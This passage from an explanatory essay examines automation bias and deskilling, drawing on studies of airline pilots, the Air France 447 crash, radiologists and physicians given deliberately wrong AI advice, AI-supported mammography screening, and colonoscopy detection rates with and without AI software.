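Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not take the next step, even when it was easy. The cockpit had other working altimeters, and all five pilots who failed to compare them strayed from their altitude.

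The airspeed failure was more dangerous. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. In a 747 the control column shakes to warn of a stall. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half of them set off the warning at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one did so 13 times.

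Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. The correlations don't establish this, because a pilot who is easily distracted might do badly on these tests even if their skills were fresh.

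The study also doesn't show directly that the pilots had become worse, because nobody had given them the same tests years earlier. An experiment reported by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971 came closer. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots could still control the plane well, but their mental skills, such as remembering procedures, had declined significantly. Hamann, Schön and Carstengerdes (2026), in *I think, therefore I hit*, describe the same general pattern, in which physical skills last for years and mental ones fade much sooner.

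### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

Finer measurements show that manual control can suffer too. Long-haul pilots make few landings because their flights are long. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at one European airline. The captains had over four times as many flying hours, but had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

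In the simulator, the autopilot failed before landing, and the pilots had to follow a radio guide beam to the runway by hand. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed beyond the limits for keeping a license. Because only nine pilots exceeded the limits, the difference between the groups could be chance. But the captains' deviations over the whole approach were also more than twice as large as the first officers'.

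The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier plane. To separate some of these factors, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both kinds of fleet. Long-haul pilots again did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. Age or rank is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the type of plane may still explain part of it.

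These two studies probably don't contradict Casner and colleagues. They measured how closely pilots followed a beam, while Casner's group counted large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude. A rusty pilot may fly less precisely without making a serious error. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, who may have been more confident in their flying than most.

Confidence is not a reliable guide, however. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic maneuvers without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and colleagues add that the pilots had overrated their own skills. Like Kruger and Dunning's students, they might not have known that they needed practice.

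### False warnings and missing warnings

A pilot with the necessary skill may still rely on the automation at the wrong time. In some of the first research on automation bias, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied this in simulated flights in the 1990s. Crews acted on false automated warnings (errors of commission) and missed events that the automation had not flagged (errors of omission).

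Drawing on this work, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) suggest in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* that people may treat an automated answer as a replacement for looking at the evidence, when it should be only one piece of evidence. This would explain both errors, since the pilot who obeys a false fire warning and the one who misses an unflagged fault have each failed to look at the other instruments.

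The altimeter failure in Casner and colleagues' study shows that people can also make this mistake by ignoring automation. The flight director was guiding the pilots to the correct altitude, but 12 of the 16 trusted the faulty altimeter in front of them instead. Something similar may have happened, with far worse consequences, on an Air France flight in 2009.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders almost two years later. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs what happened.

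The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge. The one flying had 2,936 flying hours, and the other had more than twice as many. The plane was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Instruments and warnings | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The left speed display soon falls from about 275 to 60 knots; the stall warning sounds briefly, twice | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
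| 11 seconds | The speed displays are still unreliable | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | The other pilot has asked him to descend; he lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | The pilot flying sets full power and raises the nose again |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | He keeps raising the nose |
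| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds; the plane is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain has just returned |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The stall warning starts again | The pilot flying has begun to lower the nose |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The plane hits the sea | |

The pilots knew almost immediately that they had lost their speed readings. The procedure for this relies on setting the plane's angle and engine power to suitable values, but neither pilot called for it. The plane's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the on-screen messages listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic engine control.

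A pilot who understood high-altitude flight could have inferred, without a speed display, that the plane was slowing down and had to descend. The altimeters showed that it was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and at that height an airliner can climb so fast only by trading speed for altitude. The more experienced copilot did notice the climb and told his colleague to go down, but he then returned to looking for the fault.

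Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. BEA gives several possible reasons. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. The two short stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. And the pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign that the plane was going too fast. He later said he had the impression they had "speed", and reduced the power.

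The flight director may also have misled him. Its guidance disappeared and came back several times, and it was indicating a slight climb when the continuous stall warning began. The recorders did not store what it displayed, so the investigators had to reconstruct the guidance, and they cannot be sure he followed it. If he did, he accepted wrong automated guidance while rejecting a correct automated warning, so telling him to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have addressed only one of the two errors.

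The stall warning then became misleading as well. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that trigger the warning as invalid, so it went silent. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. The investigators thought it was probably too late to recover by then anyway.

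### Lost skill, confusing displays and missing training

People often cite the crash as an example of deskilling, but the evidence they give can point to missing training instead. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022), for instance, calls skill degradation a key factor. The BEA sentence it quotes in support concerns "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling", which describes a skill the pilots were never taught rather than one they had lost.

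The copilots' training records support the second explanation. Beyond their basic training, they had practiced for a stall in only one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, and they expected the warning. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. Both had also practiced flying with unreliable speed readings in the 2008–09 training season, but at low altitude and without the many messages they later faced. BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have been aiming for a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, a value he had memorized for a stall warning at takeoff.

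This resembles never-skilling because automation helped cause the gap in pilots' skills. Autopilots flew the planes at high altitude, so pilots had no chance to learn to fly manually there on the job, and their training did not make up for this. The A330's computers also normally prevent a stall. They stopped doing so when the speed readings failed, but the pilot flying may not have realized this.

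Fading skill may still have contributed. An internal Air France study had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly. The pilot flying had made 16 landings in six months, or about one for every 23 hours in the air. But there is no earlier test of his flying, so the investigators could not show that his skill had declined.

BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings while cruising. None of those crews had used the emergency maneuver either, and many had doubted the stall warning, so the displays and procedures confused pilots in general, not only this crew. But those planes had stayed close to their intended paths, so confusing displays cannot fully explain the crash. The difference was probably this crew's strong nose-up commands in the first minute.

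In Casner and colleagues' simulator test, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose when warned of a stall, which suggests that most airline pilots would. The comparison is only rough because the pilots in the test felt the control column shake, were not at cruising altitude and knew they were in an experiment.

The investigators asked European regulators to require regular practice in manually handling a stall, including at high altitude, and to add surprise to simulator sessions. They called for reviews of when the flight director should reappear and when the stall warning should go silent. They also recommended considering a display of the angle at which the wing meets the air. The stall warning depends on that angle, but the pilots had no direct reading of it.

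### Whether practice rules work

Regulators and airlines have since emphasized flying by hand more. Vaishya and Vaish report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued several alerts and circulars telling airlines that pilots must maintain this skill and keep checking whether the automation is behaving sensibly. The International Air Transport Association, an industry body, warns in guidance quoted by Veitch and colleagues that constant use of automation could make pilots slower to recover a plane from trouble. Within months of the crash, Air France added a simulator session on high-altitude flight without the usual protections.

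It is hard to know how much such measures have helped. Crashes like this are too rare for a change in their number to reveal much, and the industry changed equipment as well as training. By June 11, 2009, Air France had replaced the type of speed probe used on the lost plane.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Flying the Needles* suggests that frequent practice keeps pilots' control precise, and recommends giving long-haul crews extra training or some short-haul flights. But practice in diagnosing failures may do less good. In Casner and colleagues' study, seven pilots said they at least sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. BEA similarly criticized simulator training because crews usually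 know what is about to go wrong.

According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid the practice that the guidance recommends because they fear that flying by hand on ordinary flights will set off alerts in the systems airlines use to monitor flight data. The same trade article reports that 30% of pilots at one large airline used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. These findings suggest that, more than 16 years after the crash, encouraging pilots to practice has not been enough. They don't show that the rules have failed, since pilots might be worse without them.

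### How far the comparison with AI advice goes

Vaishya and Vaish want surgeons to learn from aviation. They propose a medical equivalent of flying by hand, in which trainees regularly make decisions with the AI turned off and, when it is on, form their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

The comparison is weaker for decisions that allow more time. The Air France copilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. A doctor planning an operation can often take hours, order another test or ask a colleague. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A crash that unfolded in four minutes may therefore make human supervision of slower decisions look less promising than it is.

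In another respect, pilots have an advantage over users of AI systems. When an autopilot disconnects, it is obvious that the crew must take over, even if the reason is unclear. An AI system usually presents wrong advice in the same way as right advice. Its user is more like one of Casner's pilots with a faulty altimeter and no warning, except that the pilot could check a second altimeter and the user may have no equivalent.

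The comparison fails altogether where the machine does something no person can do. Pilots can practice flying by hand because an autopilot does a task they can do too. Turning off the network that predicts sex from eye photographs would not help ophthalmologists keep that skill, because they never had it. Supervisors of such systems need other ways to find errors, such as comparing the answers with records. Radiologists who read mammograms with AI are closer to pilots, since they can look for cancer themselves.

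## Mammography: noticing when the advice is wrong

A radiologist can compare an AI system's rating of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, with their own reading. If being able to derive an answer protects people against wrong advice, it should protect radiologists here.

The ratings use a standard scale called BI-RADS. Roughly, categories 1 and 2 mean the radiologist sees nothing worrying, 3 means the patient should come back for another image soon, and 4 and 5 mean the finding is suspicious enough for a biopsy. A rating that is too low can delay cancer treatment, and one that is too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

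### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, though the researchers had prepared its suggestions. The screen also displayed heat maps, as pictures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

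The group sizes and average experience in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
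| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with five months' experience scored about as well as those with almost 11 years when the suggestions were right, but the two groups' scores differed when the suggestions were wrong.

The inexperienced radiologists typically rated their own skill at 2 out of 10 and the system's accuracy at 9, so they had good reason to follow it, especially after it had been right ten times in a row. The very experienced group is more troubling because its members had the skill to reach a different answer and still gave the correct rating less than half the time.

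### How much harm the advice did

Dratsch and colleagues did not ask the radiologists to rate the same mammograms without AI. The 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate, in which case the radiologists would have misjudged some of them anyway.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong. Without the unaided diagnoses for comparison, the 93 shared errors would look like severe automation bias.

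In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors question simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time. Doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time when the AI ran in the background and they could not see its suggestion. So most of the agreement would probably have occurred without the advice, and the difference between the two rates could be chance.

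In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the images were the same in both conditions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall.

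These readers made errors of omission by overlooking cancers that the AI had not marked, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a wrong rating. Both groups could have found the right answer by looking at the image, but did so less often than their skill would suggest.

The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

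### What the radiologists added

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment incorrectly rated about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so they had to correct many wrong suggestions to be as accurate as the suggestions alone.

The table combines their scores for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. It also gives the break-even point, the AI accuracy above which copying every suggestion would produce more correct ratings.

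| Radiologists | Correct overall in the 40 cases | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 62% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 64% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 71% | 72% |
| Copying every suggestion | 70% | |

Suppose the AI is right in 72 of 100 cases. The very experienced radiologists would get about 13 of those 72 wrong (17.7%) and correct about 13 of the AI's 28 errors (45.5%), so they would be about as accurate as the AI. At the same rates, if the AI were right 90% of the time, they would be right only 79% of the time.

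In practice, they would probably reject fewer suggestions from a better system. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, although rating a cancer as harmless is much worse than confusing two neighboring categories. And BI-RADS ratings involve judgment, so some of the disagreements may have been reasonable. Still, having a skilled person review every case did not guarantee a better result than the AI's suggestions alone.

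### Junior and senior residents

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, doctors training as specialists. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a period of training in breast imaging.

The residents read 15 invented cases written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case described the patient and the findings in words and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw one of them at random. This largely avoids the problem that harder cases may be more likely to come with wrong advice.

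| | Right next step with a suitable estimate | Right next step with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early residents, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

The misleading estimates did little or no harm to the advanced residents, who had much less experience than the experts in Dratsch and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the misleading estimates differed from the suitable ones by at least 33 percentage points, and sometimes by 80. A very low risk estimate is easy to reject when it appears next to a description of a typical cancer. The residents also received the findings in words and only had to interpret them, while a radiologist looking at a mammogram must first decide what is there. With ten residents in each group, a moderate effect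 on the advanced residents could have gone unnoticed.

Trust followed the same pattern. The advanced residents' median trust was 5 out of 5 for the suitable estimates and 1 for the misleading one. The early residents' trust fell only from 4 to 3.

Even when residents chose the right BI-RADS category in a misleading case, they followed the AI to the wrong next step 19.4% of the time. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents may hand over responsibility to the AI when a decision has consequences for the patient.

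### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

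Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Half of the altered group's recommendations were also still correct, so the effect of reading a wrong one was probably larger than 14 points.

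As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### The Swedish screening trial

The largest trial of AI in mammography had good results, even though these experiments make AI advice look dangerous. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists in this group could also use the AI to help find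 suspicious areas.

AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI. Sánchez adds that the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

The detection rates depend on how many cancers appeared later. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers, and another 1.55 were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Dividing 6.4 by the total of 7.95 gives a detection rate of 80.5%. In the standard group, the corresponding figures were 5.0 and 1.76.

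The improvement therefore came mainly from finding more cancers at screening, and the small fall in later cancers could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. The trial did not measure how many women received treatment they did not need, or whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

### How both findings can be true

AI can make radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses and still improve their results overall. In the following example, the rates for cancers the AI misses come from the eye-tracking study. The numbers for cancers it flags are invented to give roughly the same totals as the Swedish trial.

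| Out of 100 cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the AI flags | 67 | 77 |
| 10 that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 81 |

In this example, the AI helps radiologists find ten more of the cancers it flags and causes them to overlook three that they would otherwise have found. A trial that compares only the totals would show a gain of seven. The three patients whose cancers were overlooked would be hard to identify, because nobody knows what the radiologist would have seen without the AI.

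The AI in the Swedish trial also gave wrong advice much less often than the sham system. Only about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that showed up at screening or soon after, so if the AI missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would see such a miss less than once in 1,000 mammograms. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 12 of the sham system's 40 suggestions were wrong. Rare errors do less total harm, but by Bainbridge's argument about monitoring, each one may be harder to notice.

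The type of advice also differed. A radiologist can quickly check a marked spot, but checking a BI-RADS category means reading the whole mammogram again. The Swedish system also sent the riskiest mammograms to two readers, so the second could catch what the first had missed.

That safeguard depends on the score. *Performance across different versions*, a study of past screenings, found that the AI version used in Sweden scored 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected as 10, but only 45.0% of those that appeared between screenings. Under the Swedish rules, only one radiologist would read mammograms that scored below 10. The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked well, but not how the radiologists responded when the AI was wrong.

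### Explanations

One remedy is to have the AI give reasons, so that doctors can notice bad ones. The results have been mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from text and scans. One group worked alone, and three others received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

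| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% for the first one listed | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it lets physicians find and correct the AI's errors. But GPT-4 was also most accurate in this format, so part of the gain may have come from better advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that the list of five diagnoses created a higher risk of following incorrect advice.

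Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

Even when an AI cites sources that doctors can check, they sometimes abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw an AI's answers with sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

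The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. These judgments were useful, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But support could also mislead the physicians.

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
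| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The last row includes only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random. Physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been quicker to see support for a different one. Even so, the table shows why a citation alone should not reassure a doctor, since an answer can be wrong even when its source is genuine and relevant.

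### Showing how confident to be

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help, in a trial similar to the one in Pakistan with 44 physicians. Seventy-two physicians who had taken AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, along with a numerical rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation.

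The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. This is some of the clearest evidence for any remedy, because the trial included wrong advice and randomly assigned who received the cues.

The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families, not by using ChatGPT's own confidence, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion. This may work better than a confidence figure from the system that made the mistake. By Goldman's reasoning about experts, the other models' judgments are useful only if the models do not all make the same errors. The physicians received the general accuracy figure and the individual ratings together, so the trial cannot show which helped.

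### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors could also commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as Vaishya and Vaish propose for surgical trainees. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a supervision method that requires trainees to do this. Committing first at least ensures that doctors look at the evidence, and it leaves a record of what they thought.

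Answering first does not stop physicians from changing a right answer afterward. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had answered first, but they still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong AI answer. The published counts also imply that the AI was right in about 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

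In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes (about 7% of all assessments) were from right to wrong. That figure is not comparable with the much higher share of wrong ratings in Dratsch and colleagues' study, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

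To find out whether answering first helps, researchers have to compare it with seeing the advice first. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders. AI improved physicians' diagnoses in both, but physicians using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a stricter version in which two radiologists didn't see the AI's result until they had finished reading each mammogram. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in this study did not reduce the number of cancers found.

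In this arrangement, the AI cannot influence the first reading, so a cancer it misses is as likely to be noticed as before. The discussion is more vulnerable to automation bias, because everyone there can infer that the AI selected any mammogram that neither radiologist did. The arrangement also saves less work than the Swedish trial's method if both radiologists stay, and it requires them to read mammograms well without help.

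## Colonoscopy and programming: whether skill fades or fails to form

Colonoscopy studies provide some of the first direct evidence on whether doctors who get used to AI can still work as well without it. Experiments with programmers have tested whether people learn a skill when AI helps them from the start.

### How polyp detection software works

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while pulling the tube back. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and can often be removed during the examination. A single examination misses about a quarter of them. Some are hidden behind folds, and others appear on the screen but the doctor does not recognize them.

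Detection software analyzes the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, the general name for such growths. The doctor decides whether each box contains a real polyp and what to do about it. The doctor still steers the camera, so the software cannot mark a polyp that never comes into view.

The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. When doctors use AI software, this rate measures the doctor and the software together. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) found that at an Austrian hospital, the rates with the software were 42.9% for trainees and 39.8% for experts. In the years before the hospital had the software, they were 21.5% for trainees and 33.3% for experts. The trainee figures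 come from small numbers of procedures, but somebody who saw only the assisted rates could not tell the trainees from the experts. To find out what doctors can do themselves, researchers have to look at procedures done without the software.

### Days without AI in Poland

Four Polish clinics introduced detection software in late 2021. As part of a trial, it then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the software arrived with unassisted procedures from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

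The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only days with and without AI would have made the software appear to add about three percentage points, although the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that published trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had already been using it.

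Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 procedures from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with and without AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each colon. The patients' age and sex matter a great deal (the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

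The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, so the women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. A rate that is high partly by luck tends to fall on its own, and the researchers mention this as a possible reason why rates fell most at the clinics where they started highest.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to forget within three months how to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have searched less carefully. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes traveled a shorter distance over the screen when detection software was on. Doctors might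 keep this habit when the software is off, and a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

### After the software was removed in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.) Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp 5 millimeters or larger.

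| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 doctors with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 doctors with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start.

After adjustment for the doctors and the patients, the less experienced doctors kept almost none of their gain. They seem to have kept part of it in the unadjusted figures, but mostly because three of the seven, who had started with the lowest rates in the group, did about 100 procedures each in the first phase and only 14, 17 and 25 in the last. The other four went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which the doctors found polyps less often.

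These figures could also hide a small loss. The less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, and any improvement from practice in that time could have made up for any slight setback from AI.

### Comparing the two studies

The Polish study included only experienced doctors, so the fairest comparison is with the six experienced Norwegians.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
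|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unassisted procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, with the size judged by eye |
| When the later procedures took place | On days without AI, while AI was in routine use | After AI had been removed |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

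The odds ratio is the odds of a detection after AI was introduced divided by the odds before, so 1 means no change. In Poland, the odds were 226 to 569 before, or about 0.40, and 145 to 503 after, or about 0.29. The ratio is 0.73, or 0.69 after adjusting for differences between patients.

The Polish and Norwegian results are closer than they seem, although only the Polish study found a significant loss. The Norwegian interval includes anything between a fall from 28.3% to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish interval includes a fall of only about two percentage points. By a standard calculation, two studies of the same true effect would differ by at least as much as these two did about 7% of the time.

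If the difference is real, timing may explain it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may become less careful while they regularly use AI and recover after they stop using it.

The difference may also come from what the researchers counted. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss small adenomas, the Polish measure would show it, but the Norwegian measure would not, because it leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimeters. Consistent with this, the Polish study found about as many advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, before AI (0.062 per procedure) as afterward (0.063). But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

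A change in patients is a less likely explanation for the Norwegian result. In the last phase, 8.0% of the experienced doctors' patients were returning for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer, down from 11.4%. These patients are about twice as likely as those with symptoms to have a polyp, so a smaller share of them would slightly lower the detection rate and would not hide a loss of skill.

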